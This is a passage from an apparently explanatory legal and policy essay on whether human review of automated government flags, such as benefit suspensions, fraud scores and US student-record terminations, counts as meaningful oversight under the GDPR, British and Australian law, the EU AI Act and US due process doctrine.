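These findings show that human oversight can work. They also suggest that it works when reviewers have information that did not come from the score, as the screeners did about each family. The smaller racial gap does not by itself prove that the screeners made better decisions, since they could still have made many mistakes about individual children. Their response to the wrong scores is stronger evidence, because those scores were actual errors. Green could accept these findings and still object that most policies require a human reviewer without requiring evidence that the reviewer can catch errors in that particular job.

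His next premise is that the promise of oversight makes flawed tools easier to adopt and to defend. The public feels reassured, and when something goes wrong the agency can blame the caseworker, who neither built the tool nor chose to use it. The Solicitor General's defence of SAVE similarly held the states responsible for what they did with a flag.

This is the hardest premise to test, because it depends on what governments would have done otherwise. If a ministry would have abandoned a poor tool because it could not promise human review, the promise did harm. If it would have let the software act alone, even a hurried reviewer probably saved some people. Full automation is a real alternative, as Michigan's unemployment system shows. A rule requiring review can also give a claimant someone to call and a conscientious official the authority to reject a flag.

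Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that its planned oversight works, and submit both to public scrutiny before the system goes into use. He does not propose removing people from the process. These requirements would delay some useful tools, and an agency might design an easy test for itself. HMRC could have tested its oversight with little effort, since a reliance drill on a few dozen files from the pilot would have shown how many eligible families its temporary staff could recognise without the payroll check.

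## When a person in the process counts as the decision-maker

Green's doubts about human reviewers matter legally because some laws restrict decisions made by a machine alone, and applying them requires distinguishing real reviewers from nominal ones. The test is whether human involvement is meaningful, which depends on the reviewer's information, time, competence and authority.

Information means evidence other than the flag, such as Nora Byrne's payslips. Time matters even for people who distrust the system, since Kazim and Tomlinson report that a heavy workload can make them over-rely on it anyway. Competence means knowing how a flag can be wrong and how to check it. In one experiment Kazim and Tomlinson describe, people stopped trusting an automated aid after seeing it make errors. But if the researchers explained why it might err, people relied on it more, sometimes when they should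 not have. Authority means the power to clear the person who was flagged.

The EU's data protection authorities adopted a similar test in their 2018 guidelines. An agency cannot avoid the rules on automated decisions by having someone routinely apply a computer's results. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines do not list time as a separate requirement, but a reviewer needs enough of it to consider all the data.

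### Three hard cases

Marta, a hypothetical benefits officer, gets a spreadsheet of 500 flagged claimants and approves every suspension within an hour. She has ten years' experience and can open any file and delete any row. But she spends an average of seven seconds on each person, which is too little time to open a file. If she had spent the hour reading ten files properly and approved the other 490 unread, only those ten people would have had a human reviewer.

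Seven seconds can be enough for a simpler question. Suppose a benefit ends by law on a child's twentieth birthday and each row shows the child's date of birth. Marta can quickly see whether the computer has applied the rule correctly, but she can't tell whether the date is right.

Daniel works in an office whose manual requires him to suspend every flagged student grant. He spends an hour on one file and finds a court document showing that the police record behind the flag belongs to another man with the same name. He writes a note saying so and suspends the grant. His note may help the student later, but the suspension would have gone ahead without him, so he was not its decision-maker.

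Daniel can be a real reviewer without the power to ignore the law. If a statute bars payments to students with a certain conviction, he may have no discretion to pay a student who has one, but he still needs the authority to find that a particular student does not. His authority is harder to judge if he can clear a student only with a supervisor's signature. That rule would make review meaningless in an office where supervisors never sign, but it does not always do so. The American child welfare screeners worked under such a rule and still overruled many wrong scores.

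In the last case, a city housing office buys a fraud score from a national agency. The office's staff interview applicants, read their documents and may override the score, yet they refuse 97 of every 100 people who score badly. The staff seem to meet all four conditions, and the agency can say it only supplied a number. The housing office cannot tell applicants why they scored badly, because only the agency knows how the score works.

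### When producing a score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The 2018 guidelines give the denial of child benefit as an example of a legal effect. Solely automated decisions with such effects are allowed if a contract makes them necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards.

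In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case similar to the housing case (SCHUFA, C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms, withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

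The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the Court reasoned, people would lose the protection of Article 22. The GDPR requires an explanation of automated decisions, but the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the agency, which could explain it, would not have to.

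On this reasoning, the fraud agency in the housing example probably makes a decision each time it issues a score, although the Court was ruling on contracts, not public services. The agency would then need a law that authorises its automated decisions, or one of the other exceptions. The housing staff's interviews would not change this, because staff still refuse almost everyone with a poor score.

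The main difficulty with the ruling is how to measure strong reliance. A recipient may follow a score in 97% of cases because it trusts the score too much, or because its own careful enquiries keep confirming it. The same score could also count as a decision in one city and only as information in another, depending on how each uses it, and the agency supplying it may not be able to tell which. But the agency can ask its customers how they use the score more easily than a refused applicant can, and it could require an answer before supplying the score.

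Nora could try a similar argument about the Home Office's travel match. HMRC stopped payments in 95% of the cases it received. The match roughly fits the GDPR's definition of profiling, which includes using personal data to evaluate someone's location or movements, although it was not a probability score. British courts may take account of SCHUFA but need not follow it, because the Court ruled after the UK left the EU.

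Courts have also looked at what the human reviewers did. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the computer's signals, but the court found their part little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications they had. A public agency that relies on human review would be wise to keep records of its reviewers' qualifications and of what they did in each case.

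### Britain's 2025 Act

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with new rules, which took effect in February 2026. Under these rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not list conditions for meaningful involvement, but anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can make regulations specifying what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

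The Act also generally allows an organisation to take significant decisions by automated means alone, provided that it tells the person about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The old rule prohibited such decisions unless an exception applied. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

HMRC stopped Nora's payment under the old rule, which gave it a good reason to maintain that staff, not software, had suspended each payment. Under the new rule, it could in principle let software suspend payments and offer her the safeguards afterwards. That might even suit her better than a token review, because if HMRC admits that the decision was automated, she has a statutory right to have a person look at it. If it says that temporary staff were meaningfully involved, she must dispute that before she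 can claim the right, and she probably doesn't know how long anyone spent on her file. Agencies can therefore gain by overstating the role of their staff.

### The Australian letter that decided nothing

European law gives people more protection if no human took part in a decision, whereas in Australia the absence of a human can mean that no decision was made. In the leading case, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the tax office sent Mr Pintarich a letter saying he could settle his debt by paying about A$839,000, including interest, by the end of January 2015. He borrowed the money and paid, but the tax office later told him he still owed a large amount of interest.

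An official had entered details into a template system, which generated the letter. He had not seen it before it went out and had not decided to waive the interest. Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court held that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion by a mental process and then express it. Nobody had reached the conclusion in the letter, so it did not bind the tax office.

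The majority's view protects public revenue from badly worded template letters. If one mistaken letter could waive a debt, a software error could waive thousands of debts. But it leaves people who receive an official letter unable to tell whether it reflects a decision. Justice Kerr, who dissented, wrote that complex decisions without human mental processes were "for better or worse, rapidly becoming unremarkable", and that the law should adapt.

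The same reasoning could harm someone whose benefit a computer has stopped, because the agency might argue that there is no decision to appeal if no official considered the case. Australian statutes on social security and migration avoid this problem for many decisions by treating the computer's output as the decision of the responsible official. Where no such provision applies, a court might still help, for instance by ordering the agency to pay what the statute says it owes.

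### The AI Act's rule on oversight

The EU's AI Act instead regulates the tool and the people who watch it. Its Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, a term the article uses explicitly. A separate article requires the agency using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

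Awareness is a modest goal, since learning about the bias only partly helped Skitka's students. An agency could satisfy this part of Article 14 with a well-designed screen and a training course, without measuring how many wrong flags its staff catch.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Nobody may act on such a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. Suppose each reviewer would wrongly confirm 30 of every 100 false matches. If they judge independently, both will confirm only about nine. If the second reviewer always agrees with the first, both will confirm all 30, so the second review adds little protection.

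This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exception has a practical basis, since a small border post at night may not have two trained officers. But these are the areas where states most often want to recognise people from a distance, and a wrong match there can lead to detention.

The Act also misses many of the systems that produce flags. The amended text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines an AI system as one that "infers" how to generate its outputs. Under a recital to the Act, this definition should not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. The Dutch risk model would very probably meet the definition, but a program that compares two lists, as HMRC's travel match did, may well not.

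None of these oversight rules yet apply to benefit or migration systems. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in fields such as benefits, migration and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring many of their existing systems into compliance.

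The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards and national supervisory arrangements, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European standards bodies had indeed missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards needed, on quality management.

The same regulation weakened an existing duty. Since February 2025, organisations using AI had been required to ensure that their staff understood it sufficiently. Now they need only take measures to support staff in developing that understanding. But the regulation also lets more organisations use sensitive personal data, if strictly necessary, to look for bias in their systems. Its example is a tool that scores applications for public permits. A permit office could use such data to check whether its tool wrongly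 flags one ethnic group more often than another.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real", since the EU only gave itself more time. People whom these systems flag have the opposite complaint, because they must wait another 16 months for the Act's protections. Until then they can still rely on Article 22, which the AI Act does not affect. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in a separate bill, but the regulation adopted in July amends only the AI Act and two laws on aviation and machinery.

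### Judicial review of over-reliance

In England, a person can also challenge an official's reliance on a tool without proving that the decision was automated. In judicial review, a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it reached the best result. Kazim and Tomlinson argue that several existing grounds for review could cover automation bias.

An official must take relevant considerations into account, so one who follows a flag and ignores Nora's payslips may be acting unlawfully. Using an output for a purpose it was not meant for may be an error of fact or bring in an irrelevant consideration. HMRC can be criticised for this because the Home Office had warned that a travel match could not establish where somebody lived.

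Officials must also make reasonable enquiries before deciding, a duty that comes from the *Tameside* case of 1977. Marta would struggle to show that she met it. But courts usually let the public body judge how much enquiry is enough, and intervene only if no reasonable authority would have stopped where it did. An agency with 40,000 flags and few staff will say it could not investigate each one fully.

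Finally, officials with discretion must not fetter it by applying a rule so rigidly that they never consider an exception. Kazim and Tomlinson cite *Lavender*, a 1970 planning case. The housing minister refused a company permission to dig gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse unless the agriculture minister dropped his objection. The court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had in effect let a colleague decide. Daniel's manual similarly leaves the decision to the department that issued the flag.

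Kazim and Tomlinson acknowledge that, as of 2023, no court had applied these principles to automation bias. They expect cases to be easier when the official's mistake is visible. If the decision letter does not address a payslip that Nora sent, for example, the court can quash the decision without asking whether a computer caused the oversight.

It is much harder to prove that a whole office defers to its software. Officials rarely admit that they do whatever the computer suggests. The best evidence would be records of how often they depart from its suggestions, but an agency may not collect such records, may keep them too general, or may refuse to publish them. Even good records can mislead, as the invented offices in Leeds and Hull showed.

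### 1.3 million students and a police database

In the spring of 2025, the American government ended the records of thousands of foreign students after a computer match. The lawsuits that followed revealed in unusual detail what the people in the process did. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) keeps a database of foreign students called SEVIS, in which universities report who is enrolled. In March, ICE staff began checking the students in SEVIS against the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), a police database. They called this the Student Criminal Alien Initiative.

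NCIC includes records of people who were arrested but never charged, people whose charges were dismissed, and missing persons. Andre Watson, the senior official whose staff did the work, confirmed this in court on 29 April 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (2025). He agreed that ending a student's record on a match alone could fairly be called inappropriate, but said that his staff had carried out a "case-by-case review".

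According to Watson, between 10 and 20 federal employees, with help from contractors, ran the names of just under 1.3 million students through NCIC in two to three weeks. They got more than 16,000 hits, cut these to 13,900, and compared the two sets of records to make sure each hit concerned the same person. About 6,400 names remained. ICE sent these to the State Department, which issues visas, in daily spreadsheets sorted by charge and outcome.

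This work removed about 60% of the hits, and a later quality check found only 23 students whom ICE had confused with somebody else. If employees had spent all of those weeks on the 13,900 hits, they could have given each one three to ten minutes. But they were mainly checking whether the student and the person in the police record were the same. They do not seem to have asked whether the record was a lawful reason to end the student's status. Staff can therefore discard many flags even in a system with a trigger, if they discard them all for one kind of mistake.

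One batch shows how the rest of the process worked. At 4.58 pm on 1 April, Watson sent the State Department 735 names for "review and any action deemed appropriate". At 3.35 pm the next day, an official replied that the department had checked the names against its systems. The official asked ICE how to prioritise revoking the valid visas, and asked it to end the SEVIS records of students whose visas had already expired. The email did not ask ICE to end the records of the students with valid visas. Fifteen minutes later, a division chief at ICE's parent department ordered staff to end the records of everyone on the list.

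The chief had just over a second for each name. The speed matters because it is hard to find anyone who had already judged the cases individually. ICE's staff had verified identities and sorted charges. The State Department had spent less than a day on the batch, and Watson did not know what its review involved. Every name on the lists came back, and the department revoked more than 3,000 valid visas. The American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy* concludes that it is unclear whether case-by-case review at either department spared anybody.

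Akshar Patel, whose lawsuit led to the hearing, was in the batch of 735. Police in Texas stopped him for reckless driving in November 2018, and the charge was dismissed the following February, according to a restraining order in *Patel v. Lyons* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Judge Ana Reyes noted that his entry clearly recorded the dismissal and that he had told the government about the incident at least twice. When she asked whether anybody had assessed whether he should remain in the country, Watson replied that staff had examined each record "based on the criminal history".

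The government's lawyer said that ending a SEVIS record was only a "red flag" for universities or other agencies to follow up, and that Patel had been in the country lawfully throughout. Yet ICE's stated reason was that he had failed to maintain his status, and the government told students in that position on its website to apply for reinstatement or leave immediately. The lawyer conceded that this reason was the wrong option to choose from the software's menu. He guessed that somebody had chosen it because no other option had a box for details of the police record. Reyes suggested that ICE could have written to the universities instead.

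ICE relied on the State Department's review, the State Department started from ICE's list, and the government's lawyer left the consequences to the universities. Each could describe its own part as one step in someone else's decision. The Court of Justice faced the same problem in SCHUFA, with only two organisations involved.

### The rulings of 2026

Reyes ruled for Patel on 27 February 2026, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Patel v. Lyons* listed no appeal by late July. Her colleague Sparkle Sooknanan, who later ruled on SAVE, followed that reasoning on 18 March in *Bushireddy v. Lyons*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. A government witness had told Sooknanan that ICE's student office ended about six records on its own initiative in 2024, generally in emergencies such as a threat to kill a teacher. From January to early May 2025,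 it ended about 5,500.

Mansi Reddy Bushireddy, a computer science graduate from India, was arrested for shoplifting in 2023. Prosecutors dropped the charge after she completed a course and community service. Under the regulations, a conviction for a violent crime with a possible sentence of more than a year can end a student's status. Her case met none of these conditions, and the spreadsheet entry ICE relied on contained the word "DISMISSED". Nobody warned her or asked for her side before ICE ended her record.

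The government argued that the court should not decide the case because the dispute was over, since ICE had restored her record and had no plans to terminate it again for the same reason. Sooknanan answered that ICE had not ruled out terminating it for a similar reason, that the record would permanently show the termination, and that her visa was still revoked. The government also argued that she should have used the Privacy Act to correct her record. But that Act gives no rights to foreign students, so she would have had no remedy under either law.

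The agency's remaining defence was that ending a SEVIS record was not a final decision, because only an immigration judge or another agency could end the student's status. This resembles the argument that succeeded in *Pintarich*, but Sooknanan asked whether the agency had finished deciding and whether legal consequences followed, not whether anyone had thought carefully. She wrote that the thoroughness of the process was "questionable", but that it had ended with the termination, which could take away a student's right to work and to remain in the country. Under this test a careless decision still counts, so an agency cannot avoid review by showing that nobody considered the case.

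The judge then found the decision arbitrary and capricious, which in American law means that the agency could not rationally explain it. ICE's file consisted of a few emails and part of a spreadsheet, and nothing in it connected a dismissed shoplifting charge with a failure to maintain status, so she did not need to decide whether officials had deferred to a computer. This is the easier kind of case that Kazim and Tomlinson described, in which the overlooked fact is plain from the file. She also did not decide whether ICE had violated due process, so her ruling does not settle whether ICE had to hear from Bushireddy first.

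Manoj Mashatti's case was less clear. He had been arrested for drink-driving, and ICE did not know the outcome of the charge when it matched him. An official who looked at his entry would have seen a gap instead of a word like "DISMISSED". Judge Richard Leon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia still ruled for him in *Mashatti v. Lyons* (2026). Leon rejected the argument that the termination had not ended Mashatti's status, and noted that courts across the country had almost unanimously rejected the claim that these disputes were over. A federal court in South Dakota reached a similar result in June for a researcher with a dismissed drink-driving charge, according to Bloomberg Law's *Individual Employment Rights/Due Process (D.S.D.)* (2026).

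ICE restored the records in late April 2025, but the State Department did not restore the visas. A student can stay in the United States on an expired or revoked visa but needs a new one to return, so visiting a sick parent abroad could mean losing a place at university. A policy ICE announced on 26 April 2025 leaves much of the original process in place. AIP reports that the State Department may consider information from ICE when it revokes a visa, and that ICE may then end the student's record because of the revocation. The only new check is that ICE must first confirm the revocation. The State Department said it had revoked 8,000 student visas during 2025, mostly after encounters with the police. It has not said how many revocations began with an NCIC match.

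The visas may also be harder to challenge than the records. Sooknanan wrote that no court could review the State Department's revocations. Two days later, Judge Patti Saris in Boston held that courts could review the mass revocations and let a challenge by a group of universities proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Student Visa Revocation Challenge Survives Dismissal* (2026). If Sooknanan is right, the government could still revoke a student's visa over a police match, and the student could not ask a court whether anybody had read the file.

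## Whether the hearing must come before the action

Judge Sooknanan left open whether an agency must hear from someone before it acts. American courts approach that question through two Supreme Court cases from the 1970s, both about people who had lost a benefit.

### From a fixed rule to a balance

Twenty New Yorkers on welfare brought the case that the U.S. Supreme Court decided as *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). One of them, Juan DeJesus, had lost his payments for refusing treatment for drug addiction, though he said he did not use drugs. Officials restored his payments the day after he filed his complaint, but never determined whether he used drugs.

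After the lawsuits began, New York City adopted a procedure more generous than the one HMRC used in 2025. A caseworker had to discuss any doubts with the recipient, and a supervisor then sent a letter giving reasons. The recipient had seven days to ask a more senior official for a review, and could send a written statement. But recipients could not appear in person until their payments had stopped. State rules required a hearing within ten working days of a request and a decision within another twelve, but officials did not meet those deadlines.

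The Court held that welfare recipients must be able to speak to the decision-maker and question adverse witnesses before the city stops their benefits. Stopping benefits during a dispute may deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". Someone looking for food and rent money is also in a poor position to challenge the welfare office.

The city replied that most people do not challenge the end of their payments, so holding hearings only afterwards means holding fewer of them. The majority agreed that prior hearings would cost more and that the city would seldom recover money from ineligible people, but thought that prompt hearings and better use of staff would limit the expense. Justice Black dissented, objecting that the government would have to keep paying money it did not owe and that nobody could tell "what tomorrow's balance will be".

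Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, Powell (1976) wrote for a majority that weighed the interests and ruled against the recipient. Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. The agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him by letter that it had provisionally found him fit for work. He disagreed in writing, and the agency stopped his benefits. He argued that *Goldberg* entitled him to an in-person hearing before they stopped.

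Powell replaced the fixed rule with three factors. A court considers the private interest at stake; the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure and the probable value of additional safeguards; and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, so Powell expected the typical recipient to suffer less than someone on welfare. The evidence came mostly from medical reports, and a doctor can explain medical findings better in writing than a claimant can aloud.

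Eldridge had a prior hearing in the broad sense, because he saw the agency's reasons and answered them before it acted. The dispute was about whether he was also entitled to an in-person hearing beforehand. The case would give little support to an American agency that suspended payments before writing to anyone, as HMRC did with Child Benefit.

Justice Brennan, who had written *Goldberg*, thought the majority was guessing about the hardship of losing benefits. After Eldridge's benefits stopped, he suffered harm that back payments would not have undone. His lender foreclosed on the family home and creditors repossessed the furniture, so he, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed.

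### The balance as an inequality

Citron cites Judge Richard Posner's reading of the *Mathews* test, in which the aim is to minimise the combined cost of wrong decisions and of the procedure for avoiding them. On that reading, the hearing must come first when

e × H > C

Here e is the share of flagged people whom a prior hearing would save from a wrongful action, H is the harm each of them would otherwise suffer, and C is the extra cost to the state per flagged person. Powell wrote no formula, and he said that financial cost alone does not decide whether the hearing must come first.

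Suppose an agency flags families who receive £200 a month, and a prior hearing would save 35 in every 100 of them from a wrongful suspension. The hearing costs the state £90 per flagged family, in staff time and in payments it cannot recover. A wrongly suspended family eventually gets the withheld money back, so the harm is overdraft charges, missed bills and worry, at perhaps £100 a month.

If the agency corrects its mistakes within a month, the left side is 0.35 × £100, or £35. That is less than £90, so the agency may act first. If correction takes six months, the left side is £210 and the hearing must come first. The threshold is just over two and a half months. An agency's procedure could therefore start out lawful and become unlawful merely because the agency let a backlog grow.

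A family with no savings might suffer £300 of harm in the first month. The left side would then be £105 after one month, and the hearing must come first even if the agency corrects its mistakes fairly quickly. This is roughly the reasoning in *Goldberg*.

Eldridge had already answered in writing, which weakened his case for a further hearing in person even though he faced a wait of more than a year at £100 a month. If that hearing would have saved only five people in every 100, it would have prevented an average of 0.05 × £1,200, or £60, of harm per person over a year, which is still less than £90. The value of a safeguard depends on what the person already has, so the case for a first letter can be very strong when the case for an oral hearing is weak.

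The same inequality can justify stopping a traveller flagged as dangerous without hearing from them first. Suppose that one such flag in 1,000 is right, that an attack would do £50 million of harm, and that holding the hearing first would mean letting the flight leave with the traveller aboard. The expected cost of waiting is then £50,000 for each person flagged. A missed flight costs an innocent traveller £500, and a hearing would clear 90% of those flagged, so the left side of the inequality is only £450 and the officers may act first.

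The emergency justifies the stop, but once the traveller is off the plane, an interview no longer endangers the flight. If the interview costs £300 and each further day of exclusion does £400 of harm, one day's delay gives 0.9 × £400, or £360. This is more than the interview costs, so the hearing should take place within a day.

The conclusion about the stop also depends on how often the flags are right. If only one in a million is, the expected cost of waiting falls to £50 and officials should hear from the traveller first. Agencies rarely know how precise such flags are, and an official can justify almost any stop under this test by imagining a large enough disaster.

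### When the state may act first

The majority in *Goldberg* listed cases in which officials had lawfully acted before any hearing, by seizing food unfit to eat, seizing mislabelled vitamins and setting prices in wartime. Officials may generally do this when delay threatens the public and the private interest is reasonably thought less important. A flag that someone may have moved to Spain is not evidence that delay would threaten the public.

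Tax collection is an old exception to the rule that the hearing comes first. In *McMillen v. Anderson* (1877), the Supreme Court said that governments assess taxes summarily so that the process "may be speedy and effectual", but that summary does not mean arbitrary. According to Justia's *Procedural Due Process*, tax collectors may seize a person's belongings if a hearing follows. With advance warning, a reluctant taxpayer could hide those belongings. A benefit office risks less by giving warning because it controls the next payment.

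The cases on driver's licences are closer to automated flags. In *Dixon v. Love* (1977), the Supreme Court let Illinois revoke a driver's licence without a prior hearing, under a largely automatic rule based on repeated traffic convictions. The driver had been able to contest each conviction in court, so the main remaining risk was a clerical error, which he could correct by writing in. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Court had required a hearing before Georgia suspended an uninsured driver's licence after an accident, because nobody had yet considered whether he was probably at fault.

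An agency that acts on a match should ask whether anyone has already tested the facts behind it. A conviction has been through a court, but no one had tested the facts behind Nora Byrne's missing return flight or many of the arrests that led to the student-record terminations.

When the state may act before a hearing, it must hold one promptly afterwards. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a horse trainer for 15 days after a drug test on one of his horses. The Court accepted the immediate suspension but held that the trainer had a right to a prompt hearing after it. New York law did not guarantee one, so he could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether it was justified.

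English judges reach similar results without a formula. In *Cooper v Wandsworth Board of Works* (1863), a local board demolished a partly built house because the builder had not given the required notice. The statute did not mention a hearing, but the court held that the board should have heard from him first. In *Bank Mellat* (2013), a majority of the UK Supreme Court held that the Treasury should have heard from an Iranian bank before shutting it out of Britain's financial markets. Urgency can still excuse provisional action before a hearing, and Parliament can remove the duty by statute.

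Article 41 of the EU Charter gives people a right to be heard before an adverse measure is taken against them. But the Court of Justice accepted in *Kadi* (2008) that the EU may freeze a suspected terrorist financier's assets without warning, because a warning would give the suspect time to move the money. In *Kamino* (2014), a case about customs duties, it also accepted a hearing after the demand for payment, provided that the importer's agents could have the demand suspended in the meantime. At least where EU law governs the benefit, a claimant in Nora's position could use that condition to argue that a later hearing is enough only if she has a real chance of keeping the money until it takes place.

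Congress avoided case-by-case balancing for federal benefit matches. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 normally requires agencies to verify a match and notify the claimant before suspending benefits. This fixed sequence is less flexible, but officials can follow it without estimating harms, and claimants can tell when officials have violated it.

### One error, thousands of people

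Critics of automated triggers argue that *Mathews* undercounts the harm these triggers do. Their argument begins with the assumption that errors are corrected one case at a time. A doctor may misread one claimant's X-ray, and a hearing may correct the mistake, but the next claimant has a different X-ray and needs another hearing, which the state must also pay for. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court refused nine suspended pupils a full evidentiary hearing partly because schools would have to bear the cost in every future case.

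A faulty line of code affects everyone who meets its condition. Citron argues that a court weighing a single case will therefore count the whole cost of investigating the software but only a tiny fraction of the benefit. Suppose an expert charges £40,000 to find the faulty rule that ended a child's health cover, and losing the cover costs the family £2,000. That case alone does not justify the expense. But if the rule would wrongly end cover for 500 children, finding it prevents £1 million of harm.

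The last premise is that later hearings help only the people who ask for them. An agency might stop payments to 2,000 people, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 100 of those 1,000 appeal and 90 win, 910 people still go without money they are owed, and the agency can truthfully report that it reversed only 4.5% of its decisions. The parties in *Mathews* chose between similar figures. Reversal rates there ranged from 3.3% overall to 58.6% of the reconsidered decisions that claimants appealed. Powell gave both figures little weight, partly because claimants could add new evidence on appeal.

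A judge could answer that *Mathews* leaves room to add up the harm a repeated mistake does to everyone it affects, not only the claimant in court, because Powell wrote that procedural rules should reflect the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". The last premise also applies to offices without computers, as New York's own argument in *Goldberg* showed. And a prior hearing for each person might not expose a faulty rule, since 500 officials could each confirm that a family's income exceeds the limit shown on the screen. The argument is therefore a better reason to examine the software than to hold more traditional hearings.

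Defenders of automation reply that a uniform error is easier to find and to fix in bulk. Coglianese, in *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, writes that retraining one algorithm is easier than retraining two million federal employees. His example is a racially biased healthcare algorithm for which researchers quickly built a corrected prototype. He expects algorithms to pass the *Mathews* test "quite easily" whenever an agency can show that they reduce errors and costs.

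The reply is sound once somebody has found the error and knows whom it affected. According to Citron, Colorado's benefits system could not produce a list of the people whose benefits it had ended, so correcting the code would not have identified everyone who was owed money. A quick repair also does little for people harmed before anyone notices the error, as happened with HMRC's large batches.

An agency might also argue that it cannot hold a hearing about a mistake it does not yet know about. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *Parratt v. Taylor* (1981), where prison staff had negligently lost a prisoner's mail-order goods and the state could only compensate him afterwards. Citron answers that programming mistakes happen all the time, so an agency can expect and plan for them. She compares them to the error in *Zinermon v. Burch* (1990), in which a hospital admitted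 a mentally ill man as a voluntary patient although its staff could have foreseen that he was unable to consent.

### Citron's technological due process

Citron proposes examining the system as well as the individual decision. Courts would weigh the cost of investigating software against the errors the investigation would prevent in all later cases. Agencies would have to keep an audit trail recording the facts and rules behind each step of a decision. They would also have to train hearing officers about automation bias and require them to explain in detail any reliance on a computer's output.

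Her other proposals apply before anyone loses a benefit. Independent policy experts would write test cases with known answers, and the agency would run them before launch, during the rollout and whenever the policy changed. Suppliers would publish their source code, and review boards would let the public, including claimants, comment on the design. People would make the decisions that call for discretion, such as whether extenuating circumstances excuse a missed deadline.

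The main objection to openness is that it is expensive and can defeat the purpose of a check. A systems analyst told Citron that even if Colorado had published its code, deciphering it would have taken a great deal of time and money. Coglianese warns that people could learn to evade an algorithm that selects targets for audits or inspections. If HMRC announced that it looked only for absences of 12 weeks, a family living abroad could fly back after 11. Citron accepts that security systems such as the No-Fly List may need to be exempt from publication, and suggests that independent boards examine their false positives in confidence.

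Coglianese also thinks that the law requires less explanation than Citron wants. An inspector who fines a company for storing food too warm does not need to know how a thermometer works, only that it is accurate. Similarly, he would let an agency describe an algorithm's purpose and data in general terms and show that it performs as designed. The comparison suits a program that reads dates of birth, but it suits a fraud score less well, because a thermometer measures the temperature that the rule regulates, while a fraud score estimates how closely a claimant resembles other people.

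### Testing as part of due process

In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) put testing at the centre of an agency's legal duty. They conclude that using AI to decide benefits without evaluating it probably violates due process. Their argument starts from the second *Mathews* factor, the risk of a mistaken deprivation. A court cannot weigh that risk if the agency has never measured it, and an agency that adopts an untested system exposes people to a risk of unknown size.

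They think lawsuits by individuals are a poor substitute. In Michigan, where the automated fraud system had an error rate of 93%, a federal court would not let claimants sue as a group because their circumstances differed, and only four continued. The case was largely about the wording of the notices they had received, and did not examine how the state could have built a better system.

Testing only the software would not be enough either. Missouri's food assistance office relied on its staff, but it had so few that applicants could not get the required interview, and it then refused them for not having had one. A federal judge ordered the state to report on its progress. Ho and colleagues therefore want agencies to measure their staff's performance before introducing a system, so they can compare the two.

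The more a tool influences the outcome, the more testing it would need, from a simple accuracy check and occasional samples to field trials, tests for bias and continuous monitoring. An agency would also have to find out whether eligible people could still get through the process, since a fraud check that does well in accuracy tests can still drive them away.

The American tax authority's experience shows that such testing is feasible. Government auditors began checking the answers given on its telephone helpline in the 1970s, and about 87% were correct in an early, small sample. In 1989 the agency tried software that guided staff through the questions to ask, and accuracy appeared to improve by 21%. But the auditors found that nobody had checked whether staff were using the software properly, or at all, and the White House budget office refused further money until the agency had tested the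 software again.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that compulsory testing could discourage agencies from replacing bad systems and might hold software to a standard that agency staff have never met. They would allow small pilots with safeguards before full testing, and put more weight on monitoring after launch. They also concede that courts have not yet imposed a duty to evaluate whole systems and are generally reluctant to order evaluations under administrative law.

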